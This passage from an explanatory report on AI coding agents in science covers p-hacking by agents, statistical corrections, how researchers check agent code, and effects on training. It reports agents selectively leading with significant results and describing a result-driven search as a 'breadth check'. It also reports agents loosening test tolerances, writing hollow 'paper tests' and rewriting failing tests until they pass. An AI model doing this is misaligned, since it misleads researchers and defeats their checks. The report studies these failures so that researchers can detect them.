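The prompt invited a search, so these rates don't apply to a request that names one exact regression. Luna also reported significant findings in 97% of runs on real data from three published studies, after the researchers had shuffled the treatment among participants or added a made-up one.

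### Why the agent's own correction falls short

The agents often noticed the problem and tried to correct for it. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so 0.01 becomes 0.20 after 20 tests. The related Holm correction treats the smallest p-value the same way. Both work if someone settles the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis that might be reported.

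An agent instead counts the tests it happened to run. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When it reran the task on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the reruns it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. The reruns produced 129 different analyses in all. A valid list would have to include all of them, so Sol's was too short, but correcting for just 38 tests would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

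Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In another simulation, with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis on 49 datasets. In 40 of these runs it corrected for 18 tests, and in the other nine it made no correction, so similar evidence could pass in one run and fail in another. Even when agents correct a p-value, they rarely give the corrected value in the opening, where a hurried reader would see it. At most a quarter of the reports of a significant result did so.

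### Correcting the p-value with Bayes' rule

The method that Gunsilius and colleagues propose doesn't count tests. It asks how often the reported analysis would give such a small p-value, among the datasets on which the agent would choose that analysis. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one event given another to the reverse, gives the answer for any threshold *t*:

P(*p* ≤ *t*, given chosen) = P(*p* ≤ *t*) × P(chosen, given *p* ≤ *t*) / P(chosen)

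If there is no effect, a fixed analysis has a p-value of *t* or less with probability *t*, so the first term on the right is simply *t*. The remaining ratio is the selection multiplier, λ. It measures how much more often the agent picks this analysis when its result looks favourable than it picks it overall. The formula becomes:

P(*p* ≤ *t*, given chosen) = *t* × λ

Setting *t* to the reported p-value gives the corrected one. If an agent reports 0.03 and λ is 2, the corrected p-value is 0.06. For example, say that an analysis is run on 1,000 datasets without an effect and has a p-value of 0.03 or less in 30 of them. If the agent chooses this analysis for 10% of all the datasets but for 20% of those 30, it reports the analysis 100 times, and 6 of those reports have a p-value of 0.03 or less. If the data had no influence on the choice, λ would be 1 and the p-value would stay at 0.03.

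### Estimating λ on the restaurant data

Nobody can calculate λ from a language model's internals, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimated it from their reruns on random subsets of the restaurants. They first ran Luna's saved script on each subset, which takes almost no time, and sorted the subsets by whether the p-value was at or below the original 0.0252.

They then gave Luna the original prompt with each subset and let it choose an analysis from scratch. Luna described its statistical model and the hypothesis it had tested, and a stronger model judged whether these matched the original. Luna chose its original analysis again in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsets (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 other subsets (7.2%).

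If the wage rise had no effect, only 2.52% of datasets would look as favourable as the original. Luna would therefore choose the analysis about 7.3% of the time overall (0.0252 × 12.6% + 0.9748 × 7.2%). Dividing 12.6% by 7.3% gives a λ of about 1.72, which raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. That is still below 0.05, but the limited number of reruns leaves some uncertainty, and the upper confidence bound is 0.052. The researchers' test uses this bound, so the result is no longer significant under that test.

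According to the logs, the selection came from Luna's choice of employment measure. Luna used each of the main measures at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value as when it didn't, and one of them 12.6 times as often. But it often used full-time equivalents excluding managers even when another measure gave a lower p-value, so it wasn't choosing by p-value alone.

Two stronger OpenAI models had similar multipliers, and their corrected p-values were 0.051 and 0.053. Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00, so its p-value stayed at 0.041. It usually declined to lead with the most striking result, saying in one run that this "would overstate the evidence" after about 30 looks. It sometimes recognized Card and Krueger's data, but its multiplier barely changed when the researchers disguised the data. However, the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials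 without effects. Researchers therefore have to estimate λ for each model, prompt and dataset.

In the second application, a fictional pro-immigration group asked Luna for a brief on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher (p = 0.0123). It had tried six outcomes and chosen the clearest result, although it described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In 1,000 reruns, λ was 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and its upper bound stayed below 0.05, so the finding remained significant at the 5% level.

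### What the correction assumes

The prompt must be fixed and must not depend on the data. A researcher who reads the first result and asks for another version becomes part of the search and can't be reset to their state before they saw the result, so the correction would cover only part of the selection. The same is true if someone tries five prompts and publishes the result of one.

Estimating λ also requires the agent to return to its original analysis reasonably often. An agent asked to "find me something interesting" could run a different analysis almost every time, which would leave too few matches for the estimate.

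A third assumption is that the agent selects in much the same way on small subsets as on the full data. Small subsets help because they are less likely to share whatever made the analysis attractive. But they can hide patterns that influenced the agent's choice on the full data, and more reruns don't fix that. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the subsets are a small fraction of the data, but in the two applications they contained over a third of it. The subsets also have to consist of independent units, which rules out time series and many maps.

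Finally, the script must compute the right p-value, and the agent must describe its analysis accurately. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". It is a strong assumption because agents often misreport their work. Having another model judge the matches helps with the descriptions, but if the script drops the wrong restaurants, the corrected p-value is wrong too.

### How well it works and what it costs

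The researchers first tested the method on a simple program with a known preference. The program reported the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, so without correction about 22% of its results would be falsely significant. The correction reduced this to 4.2%, and in 98% of datasets it led to the same decision as the exact answer.

Real agents are harder to correct. With 640 reruns per dataset, Luna's rate of false findings fell from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97.1% to 5.9% on the data from published studies. The 5.1% is only five of 99 datasets, so the true rate could be twice as high. In 19 of the 99, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate and treated the result as not significant, which makes a low rate of false findings easier to achieve.

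The researchers added an effect on employment to the simulated trials to see how many real findings the correction would discard. The table shows the share of datasets with a significant result, based on 240 reruns for each.

| Simulated effect on employment | Luna's own p-value | After correction | Test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 2.0% | 5% (by design) |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
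| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

A researcher who already knew to test employment would have found the smaller effect in nearly four out of five trials, while the agent's corrected results showed it in half. The comparison is harsh because the agent first had to find the right outcome, and in 12 of the 99 trials it chose one with no effect.

The restaurant application took 3,000 reruns of the agent. Running a saved script costs almost nothing, but in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the script took to run. A run in Miao and colleagues' experiment cost $1.68, and at that price 3,000 reruns would cost about $5,000. The actual cost would depend on the model and the task, but researchers could probably afford it for a main result and not for every regression in a paper.

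### The m-value compares a result with other analyses

Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the m-value, which is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value, by contrast, is based on hypothetical new data analyzed in the same way.

To calculate the m-value, researchers find the share of other analyses with a result at or below the reported one and the share at or above it, then double the smaller share. If 20 of 1,000 analyses give an estimate at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. A low m-value means the result is unusual among the alternatives.

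The alternatives come from a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes the opposing and neutral personas, and the comparison set is every model the agents log that passes review, including those they don't report. For the immigration question, the set is the 4,392 models from the persona experiment. It cost about $100, and researchers can use it to check any number of claims about that question.

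The central 95% of these analyses had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a significant effect in either direction. On the effect-size scale, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than sampling did. One human analysis from an anti-immigration team had a Z statistic of −12.2, which looks overwhelming, but its m-value was 0.03.

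Of 897 analyses by human teams with a clear view on immigration, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the set. Miao and colleagues see the excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people work differently from agents, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried.

### Two answers about one finding

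Gunsilius and colleagues calculated both measures for Luna's immigration brief, using 811 analyses from 60 runs with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral requests.

| Measure | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.012 | How often this analysis would give so strong a result without an effect, if fixed in advance |
| Corrected p-value | 0.030 | The same, among datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis |
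| M-value | 0.23 | How unusual the result is among other analyses of these data |

The brief's result was fairly ordinary, with an m-value of 0.23. Nearly 12% of the other analyses were at least as negative. This isn't evidence against an effect of immigration, because if an effect is large and obvious, most analyses will find it and a typical one will have a high m-value. The m-value also doesn't rule out a search by the agent. Luna's λ of 2.42 indicates that it did select a favourable result, but many other analyses gave similar ones.

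A low corrected p-value doesn't mean a result is robust either. An agent might choose the same unusual analysis on every dataset. Its λ would then be 1, so its p-value would need no correction, even if most other analyses disagreed. The m-value could reveal that disagreement.

### What makes the comparison set fair?

An m-value is only as meaningful as the set of analyses used to compute it. Including a persona with extreme anti-immigration views would add more negative estimates to the set, making an extreme negative result look more ordinary even though the data and the reported analysis had not changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and define the m-value relative to a stated set.

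They also rebuilt the set with Codex and GPT-5.4, and the two sets agreed 93% of the time on whether a human analysis had an m-value below 0.05. So the choice between those two models mattered little, but both are from the same generation. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the belief-prompt experiment with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, agents given opposing personas no longer reached opposing conclusions. If newer models also try a narrower range of analyses, the same procedure could produce a narrower set and label more results extreme.

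Analyses that pass the review can also differ in quality. Suppose that comparing each country with itself over time is the best way to study immigration, but agents mostly compare countries with one another. The best analysis could then have a low m-value because it is rare. Specialists would have to judge whether the common analyses deserve their weight. If researchers agreed on the personas, models and review criteria before anyone calculated an m-value, they at least couldn't adjust the set of analyses to suit a result.

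### Simpler ways to limit the search

Preregistration means committing to an analysis before seeing the data. With an agent, the researcher would specify in the prompt the sample, the outcome, the controls, the test and what counts as support for the hypothesis. The agent could write and test its script on made-up data, then run it once on the real file. The ordinary p-value would need no correction for selection, but the agent could no longer respond to surprises. If the plan didn't cover restaurants that had closed for good, someone would have to decide how to handle them after seeing the data and report that decision as a departure from the plan.

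When the data are already public, readers can't tell whether someone ran an agent first and wrote the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests a solution for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label texts. Researchers commit to a procedure and a list of eligible future models, then run the final analysis on the first one released, so they can't have tried the procedure on that model beforehand. This reduced p-hacking in the paper's experiments, although four of the six later models still allowed at least one way to do it. The method doesn't solve the problem for an ordinary regression, which gives the same result whichever model writes the code.

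Holding back data allows more exploration. The agent can search freely in the data from half of the restaurants, and the researcher then runs the agent's chosen script once on the other half. This works however the agent chose the script, so nobody has to estimate λ or trust the agent's description of its search. The researcher must keep the second half out of the agent's folder and must not try again if the result is disappointing.

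Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for the test. By a rough calculation, testing on half of the data would lower the chance of finding the smaller employment effect from 79% to about 50%, and the larger one from 99% to about 86%. That is close to what the replay correction achieved, and splitting doesn't require hundreds of reruns. But the calculation assumes that the agent picks the right outcome from the first half, so splitting would probably do somewhat worse in practice. Splitting is also unattractive when there are few independent units. The immigration data contain over 150,000 people but only 46 countries, so a fair split would leave 23 countries in each half.

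Researchers can also report every specification, as they did with specification curves before agents existed. A specification curve plots the estimates from many analyses in order of size, together with the choices behind each one, so readers can see whether a result depends on one unusual choice. An agent's log makes these curves much easier to produce. But they don't give a single answer with a known error rate, and a reader faced with 4,392 estimates still has to decide which ones matter. The log also records only what the agent tried on the data it had, so researchers have to run the agent again to learn what it would have tried on different data.

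## How do researchers check agents' work, and which checks catch errors?

Most researchers check AI-written code by running it and looking at the result. This catches crashes and absurd numbers, but not errors that let the code run and give plausible results. Researchers catch more errors when they compare the output with something the agent didn't produce, such as an older program's results or a case worked out by hand. These comparisons still miss any problem that doesn't occur in the cases compared. Published rules for scientists mostly agree on this, but they are based largely on their authors' experience.

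### What researchers report doing

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analyzed 527 accounts written in the summer of 2025 by researchers, mostly at US universities. In each account, the researcher described one recent programming task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, many of which mentioned more than one check.

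| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |

These figures probably understate how much checking people did. People described a single episode from memory, and the team counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly mentioned a test suite. In the same group, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, which test individual functions.

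Respondents also rated their confidence in their own evaluation of the output. Those who reported more checks were about as confident as the others (correlation 0.05). Confidence rose with trust in the AI tool (0.33) and with respondents' belief that they could have done the task alone (0.30). Trust may have partly replaced checking, or respondents' short written answers may be too crude a measure of what they did.

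Running the code was sometimes enough. Someone who wants different colours in a bar chart can see from the chart whether the change worked. Running the code is weaker evidence that an error has been fixed, because an error message can disappear when the new code skips the data that caused it. Yet in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, respondents mentioned no other check. One respondent admitted that the longer and more complicated the code got, "the less I read it".

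Most of these researchers weren't using agents. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% and Claude Code for 1.4%. An agent usually runs its code before it reports back, so it has already done the most common check in the survey.

### What each check can catch

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between evidence from within the researcher's exchange with the AI and evidence from outside it. Running the code or asking the same model to explain it gives the first kind. A hand calculation or an older program gives the second kind, which is at least partly independent of how the AI produced the code.

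Comparing an agent's program with an existing one can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for, as it did for many of the software projects in the report by Li and colleagues. It misses errors that both programs share and errors on inputs that nobody compared. The agent may also loosen the comparison, which could let a real error pass. In *Coding with AI*, a chapter of the online book *Better Code, Better Science*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack had Claude Code write a function for calculating correlations and compare it with the one in NumPy, a standard Python library. All the tests passed, but the agent had changed them to allow larger differences for large tables. Poldrack found this by looking at the changes to the test file, and accepted it because the difference was small.

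Simulated data with a known answer are useful when there is no older program to compare against. A researcher can simulate restaurants where a wage rise adds two jobs on average, then check whether the code's estimate is close to two. This catches a wrong formula, a reversed sign or swapped groups. It misses problems caused by features of the real data that the simulation leaves out, such as a special value that marks missing income. In a tutorial exercise from Meren Lab's *Agentic Coding and AI Synthesis for Life Scientists*, biologists create test data with a known answer before they write the prompt.

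Researchers can also check an agent's analysis without a simulation, by working through a small case by hand. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* recommends writing a very readable version of the analysis for a small part of the data, checking it carefully, and confirming that the full pipeline gives the same result. The researcher has to understand each step, which often exposes a wrong assumption. But a sample of ten rows is unlikely to include a problem that affects one row in a thousand, unless someone adds it on purpose.

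In independent reimplementation, a second person or program redoes the analysis from scratch. Fred Hutch suggests testing a fast function against a slow one whose loops are obviously correct. In Poldrack's chapter, the same request to ChatGPT, using the older model GPT-4o, produced regression code once with an intercept and once without. Suppose employment rose by one job per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by one in Pennsylvania. A regression of the change on a New Jersey indicator gives the correct difference of two if it has an intercept, and one if it doesn't. The disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which version is right. Two versions can also agree and both be wrong if they rest on the same misunderstanding.

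Any correct answer must satisfy certain limits and conservation laws. For example, a variable's correlation with itself must be 1, and the currents entering a junction in a circuit must equal those leaving it. One of the survey's respondents checked a few such balances by hand. Researchers can do these checks without knowing the full answer, which makes them valuable in new research. But a wrong answer can also pass these checks. For example, a simulated planet can conserve energy perfectly even if the star it orbits has the wrong mass.

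Researchers can inspect intermediate data by looking at the table after each step instead of only at the final estimate. *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to map how well communities can withstand wildfires, in which the team plotted the data at every stage and made explicit decisions about missing values. This can catch an impossible value or a missing group before it affects the result, but it depends on what people look for. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study of 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI had done, then checked whether the results made sense once something looked wrong. If an error doesn't make anything look wrong, analysts may never get to the second check.

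Software tests turn any of these checks into a program that runs again after every change. They are good at catching later edits that break working code. They miss errors that nobody wrote a test for, and if a test's expected answer is wrong, code that gives the same wrong answer will pass.

### A regression that drops the closed restaurants

Suppose a survey covers 100 restaurants in New Jersey and 100 in Pennsylvania, and each restaurant employed 20 people before New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Afterwards, 90 of the New Jersey restaurants have added two jobs on average, and the other ten have closed. Average employment at the Pennsylvania restaurants hasn't changed. The data file marks the ten restaurants as closed but leaves their employment after the wage increase blank.

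The researcher wants closures to count as zero employees, which makes the average change in New Jersey (90 × 2 − 10 × 20) / 100, a loss of 0.2 jobs per restaurant. But the agent's script removes every row with a blank before it runs the regression. This leaves only the 90 surviving restaurants in New Jersey, so the script reports a gain of two jobs per restaurant.

| Check | Does it reveal the error? | Reason |
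|---|---|---|
| Running the script | No | It finishes and prints a plausible table |
| Running the same regression in Stata | No | Stata also drops incomplete rows by default |
| Simulated data without blanks | No | The script has nothing to drop |
| Simulated data with closures left blank | Yes | The estimate is far from the known effect |
| Four New Jersey restaurants by hand, one of them closed | Yes | The average change is −3.5, but the script gives 2 |
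| A second implementation | Perhaps | It may drop the same rows |
| A limiting case in which every New Jersey restaurant closes | Yes | The answer should be −20, but no New Jersey rows remain |
| Counting rows before and after cleaning | Yes | 200 rows go in and 190 come out |
| Tests written by the same agent | Perhaps not | One may require the cleaned table to have no blanks |

A gain of two jobs is close to the 2.30 that Card and Krueger found in the real survey, so someone who knows the literature might find the wrong result reassuring. Stata gives the same result because the regression is correct for the rows it is given. The checks that catch the error either include a closed restaurant or count the rows.

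Counting rows takes one line of code. Fred Hutch also has the pipeline stop if the counts differ from what the data's documentation implies. Its instruction file includes a rule that the agent must never replace missing information with a default. According to the guide, agents tend to write code that keeps running after an error without reporting it, because this is good practice for most software, such as a website that has to stay online. With such a rule, the script should have stopped at the first blank, but the researcher would still have had to know or find out that a blank meant a closed restaurant.

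### Testing the tests

Suppose the researcher corrects the script so that closures count as zero, and keeps one test, which uses simulated restaurants without blanks. The researcher can check whether this test catches the original error by putting the faulty line back. The test still passes, so it wouldn't catch the same mistake if an agent made it again. The researcher then adds the four-restaurant case as a second test, with an expected answer of −3.5, and runs it on the faulty script. The new test fails, which shows that it catches the error, and the researcher can remove the fault.

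Programmers have used this method, called mutation testing, since the 1970s. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) calls it a falsification test. A typical deliberate fault changes "less than" to "greater than". The agent that rewrote STAR made a very similar mistake.

Deliberately adding faults to code to see whether its tests fail is most useful when one agent wrote both the code and the tests. *Twelve quick tips for AI-assisted coding in science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) warns of "paper tests", which look like tests but check nothing of substance. An agent may insert invented data or a dummy function that satisfies the test, or rewrite a failing test until it passes. A test that checks nothing will still pass after a fault is added, which reveals the problem.

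This method can't show that the expected answer is right. Suppose the agent wrongly leaves out closed restaurants, and its test checks that the four restaurants gained two jobs on average. If someone corrects the script to count the closure as zero jobs, the test fails. That failure makes the test look sensitive to errors, even though it has rejected the correct calculation. Many of the agents' tests in Wang and colleagues' experiment had this flaw. Bridgeford and colleagues therefore advise researchers to write their own tests before asking for the code, where possible, and to read any that the agent writes.

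Agents can take over much of the tedious work of planting faults. Barnes, an astronomer at the University of Washington, had them build a research tool called vaibify with over 16,000 unit tests and about 3,000 falsification tests. He also cites a 2026 analysis in which language models produced faults that resembled real bugs more closely than traditional tools did. The method is slow because the tests have to run again for each fault. Some faults also don't change the output, so someone may spend time looking for a gap in the tests that doesn't exist.

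### Isolation, stale files and records

Even a correct script can leave a project with wrong results if the agent damages files or changes them unnoticed. Barnes proposed three precautions in a November 2026 article. The first is to run the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software, so it can reach only what the project needs. Building one can take over an hour. King and colleagues' wildfire team needed a shared supercomputer and couldn't fully isolate their agents, so they restricted the agents to the project's folders.

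A container protects the rest of the computer, but it doesn't necessarily keep data confidential. If the model runs on a company's servers, the harness still sends whatever the agent reads to those servers. For sensitive data, King and colleagues suggest letting the AI write code with simulated data, then running that code on the real data somewhere the AI can't reach.

Barnes's second precaution is to track stale files, which are results that no longer match the code or data behind them. Suppose the agent corrects the script that cleans the restaurant data and reruns the regression but doesn't redraw the chart. The table now shows a loss of 0.2 jobs while the chart still shows a gain of two. Vaibify checks for changed files every few seconds and, when it finds one, marks the later steps that depend on it as unverified until someone reruns or confirms them.

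The third precaution is to keep a record of the work. Barnes recommends saving the prompts, the agent's replies, the model used and the instruction files, along with a "supervision log" of changes that people made by hand. King and colleagues prefer a log of decisions and the reasons for them, stored with the code. Such a log is shorter and easier to read than a full transcript, but it contains only what someone thought to write down. The transcript might show that the agent had removed the blank rows in response to an error message.

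Detailed records are still uncommon. Of the 24 working AI research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% provided the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### The PROOF scale

Barnes combines these practices into a six-level scale called PROOF, which stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

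| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Code and data are under version control and match each other, tests cover most of the code, and a person has approved the results |
| 2. Published | The data are public, with a statement of how the researchers used and controlled AI |
| 3. Reproducible | There are full instructions for regenerating the results, and the original researchers have followed them successfully |
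| 4. Traceable | A public record leads from the raw data to the figures, including prompts and changes made by hand |
| 5. Regenerated | A researcher has rebuilt the analysis with a different agent, with results inside limits published beforehand |
| 6. Attested | Independent researchers have done the same and confirmed it publicly |

The scale rates how well researchers have documented and reproduced a result, not whether it is true. Barnes says so, noting that even a Level 6 result can rest on bad observations, a conceptual mistake or the same bug in every version. The faulty restaurant analysis could reach Level 4 with its conclusion unchanged. The researchers would publish the data, the script and every prompt, and anyone who ran the script would get the same gain of two jobs.

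Level 5 is the first level with a real chance of catching such a mistake, because a different agent might treat the closures differently, though it might also drop them. A result that someone has checked by hand against simulated closures could remain at Level 1 only because it is unpublished. The level is therefore best read as a guide to how easily readers can investigate a result.

Level 1 requires a person to approve the results, but Barnes's software lets them do so for any reason. A researcher could approve a step after checking twenty cases by hand or after glancing at a plot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that programming tools should show what someone has checked, such as whether they compared the output with known values. Readers would learn more from such a record than from the approval alone.

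The higher levels are also largely untested. Vaibify supports only the first three levels, and Barnes has lost most of the early prompts used to build it, which are the kind of record Level 4 requires. He describes the ideas as "proposals at best or assertions at worst". It is still unknown whether checking an agent's analysis to this standard takes less effort than doing the analysis without an agent.

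### Where the published rules agree and differ

Scientists have published several sets of rules for using AI in research since late 2025. Bridgeford's group wrote for people who develop reusable scientific software, King's group for environmental scientists, and Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, for computational biologists. All three agree that the researcher remains responsible for the result and needs to know the subject well enough to recognize a bad one. They also agree that AI can help write tests but a person has to verify them. They warn against giving agents too much freedom with files and data.

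Researchers disagree most about how well they must understand the code. Auslander is the strictest, saying that researchers should verify every line and use AI-written code only if they could have worked out the underlying method themselves. Bridgeford and colleagues also want researchers to read and understand the code, but they allow for people who are still learning and use AI to help them understand it. Barnes expects most users of vaibify to judge results from plots and data files, and built its interface in JavaScript, a language he doesn't know. King and colleagues tell environmental scientists to prepare for a future with little coding.

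Part of this disagreement comes from the kind of code each author has in mind. A broken button in vaibify's interface is a nuisance that someone will notice, but a wrong line in a biologist's analysis can change a conclusion without anyone noticing. It is also realistic to read every line of a 50-line script, but not of a 50,000-line program.

Auslander also says that researchers should choose the statistical test themselves, before the analysis, because AI makes it easy to try alternatives until one gives a significant result. The other two guides set no such rule, although King and colleagues report that the lead project scientist was responsible for every major decision in the wildfire project. Gunsilius and colleagues use simulations to measure the danger of trying many tests, which Auslander doesn't measure.

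Researchers also differ on whether to have a model review the work. King and colleagues had one model write code and another criticize it. Barnes considers debate between agents worthwhile only for the hardest problems, because it is expensive and earlier studies found mixed benefits. The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* recommends writing scripts that check the output rather than asking a model to check itself. Some scientists reject language models altogether, and *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* presents two opposing views because its authors couldn't agree on whether to use them.

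Only some of this advice is backed by measurements. The warning about an agent's own tests has the best support, because Wang and colleagues found that such tests were a weak guide to whether the code was correct. Bridgeford's and King's groups both recommend starting a new session when a conversation gets long, and benchmarks show that models can become less accurate as their input grows. The advice to work out the expected answer first has indirect support. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on bad AI advice if they had to think about the problem before seeing the advice, although this took more effort.

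Other recommendations, including reading every line, keeping every prompt and moving up the PROOF scale, come mainly from experience. Bridgeford's and King's groups say they drew their rules from their own use of AI. Experience is a reasonable starting point for tools this new, but people can learn only from the errors they discover. None of the guides tests whether researchers who follow its advice publish fewer mistakes. A laboratory could run a small version of that test by planting known faults in a few scripts and counting how many its members find with each check.

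## What happens to training, journals and shared software?

Beginners seem to learn less when AI writes their code, though those who ask it for explanations do about as well as people who work without it. Most of this evidence comes from programmers, and nobody has measured whether scientists who train with agents become worse at finding errors. Journals are receiving more papers, and a long, polished analysis no longer shows that its author spent weeks on it. Agents make it easy to rewrite shared research software, which could leave scientists using different versions that nobody maintains.

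### Learning with AI help

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial with 52 software developers, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The developers did two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading its code and finding errors.

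The developers with AI help averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those developers learned.

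Scores also varied widely among the developers with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of these developers by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
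| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 developers in the first three groups averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have already been more interested in learning. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, says in its summary that the comparison doesn't establish what caused the higher scores.

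Scientists often have to learn an unfamiliar package, so the result is relevant to them. However, the participants received a flat fee and instructions to work quickly, while a doctoral student who will use a package for years has more reason to understand it. The quiz came minutes after the tasks and didn't test scientific judgement, such as whether a sample suits the question. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because they wouldn't have to stop and think about what to ask. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

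Two more studies found that how people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Among most users, those who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to the teams for two elite contests. One explanation is that having to qualify without AI selects people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. An exam without AI could similarly show which students had learned from their agents' work.

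### What expertise adds

People who know more about a task also get more out of an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model rated each user's expertise at the task, judged whether the session had succeeded, and checked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests.

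Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added little. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The ten largest occupational groups, which included scientists, all had success rates within seven percentage points of the software workers' rate.

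The link between expertise and success may partly come from how the study measured them. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and the study counted passing tests as evidence of success, so someone who asked for tests could score higher on both. The measure of success also misses silent errors. A novice who accepts a regression that left out the closed restaurants could count as successful, so the benefit of expertise in science may be larger than these figures suggest.

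The two studies don't establish that agents erode the expertise they depend on. The trial measured knowledge of a programming library, while the sessions suggest that a background in programming matters fairly little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also points out that usage records show how people apply skills they already have, not whether they are gaining new ones. Many of the experts in these sessions presumably learned their subjects before coding agents existed.

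### The apprenticeship argument

The worry about training is that students who leave routine work to agents may never develop the judgement needed to check it. A research assistant who cleans the restaurant survey by hand, for example, learns to ask how many rows a script dropped, and will still know to ask this years later as a supervisor.

Brookings' commentators expect agents to cost far less than research assistants for tasks such as searching the literature, labelling data and running analyses. Students could then get less practice at these tasks. The effects would take years to appear, because today's senior scientists learned without agents and can still check the agents' work. Professors also have little reason to consider the lost training, since most assistants they train go on to work for someone else.

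One reply is that students can learn by supervising agents. They can see a whole project from question to result, and the commentators note that it has never been easier for them to start their own research. The trial partly supports this, because developers who asked questions about generated code did well on the quiz. But those who had the assistant repeatedly fix or check their code took the longest and scored the lowest. Supervision probably teaches more if students have to work out for themselves what is wrong. For example, a student could analyze ten restaurants by hand before seeing the agent's results, then explain any difference.

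Another reply is that earlier tools also removed routine work. Statistics packages spared economists from calculating regressions by hand, and the commentators recall that Socrates worried writing would weaken people's memory. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, the astrophysicist Hogg (2026) considers a comparison with calculators, which spare schoolchildren from doing long division once they have learned the idea. He rejects it because he thinks doctoral students should be writing code, reading papers and plotting results. The comparison with statistics packages is also limited, because an agent can take over the researcher's choices as well as the arithmetic.

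The apprenticeship argument is plausible but applies to some tasks more than others. A student learns little about employment from converting file formats but a lot from deciding what a blank entry means. A supervisor could give the file conversion to an agent and leave the decisions about blank entries to the student, even if the agent would make them faster.

### What does a submitted paper signal?

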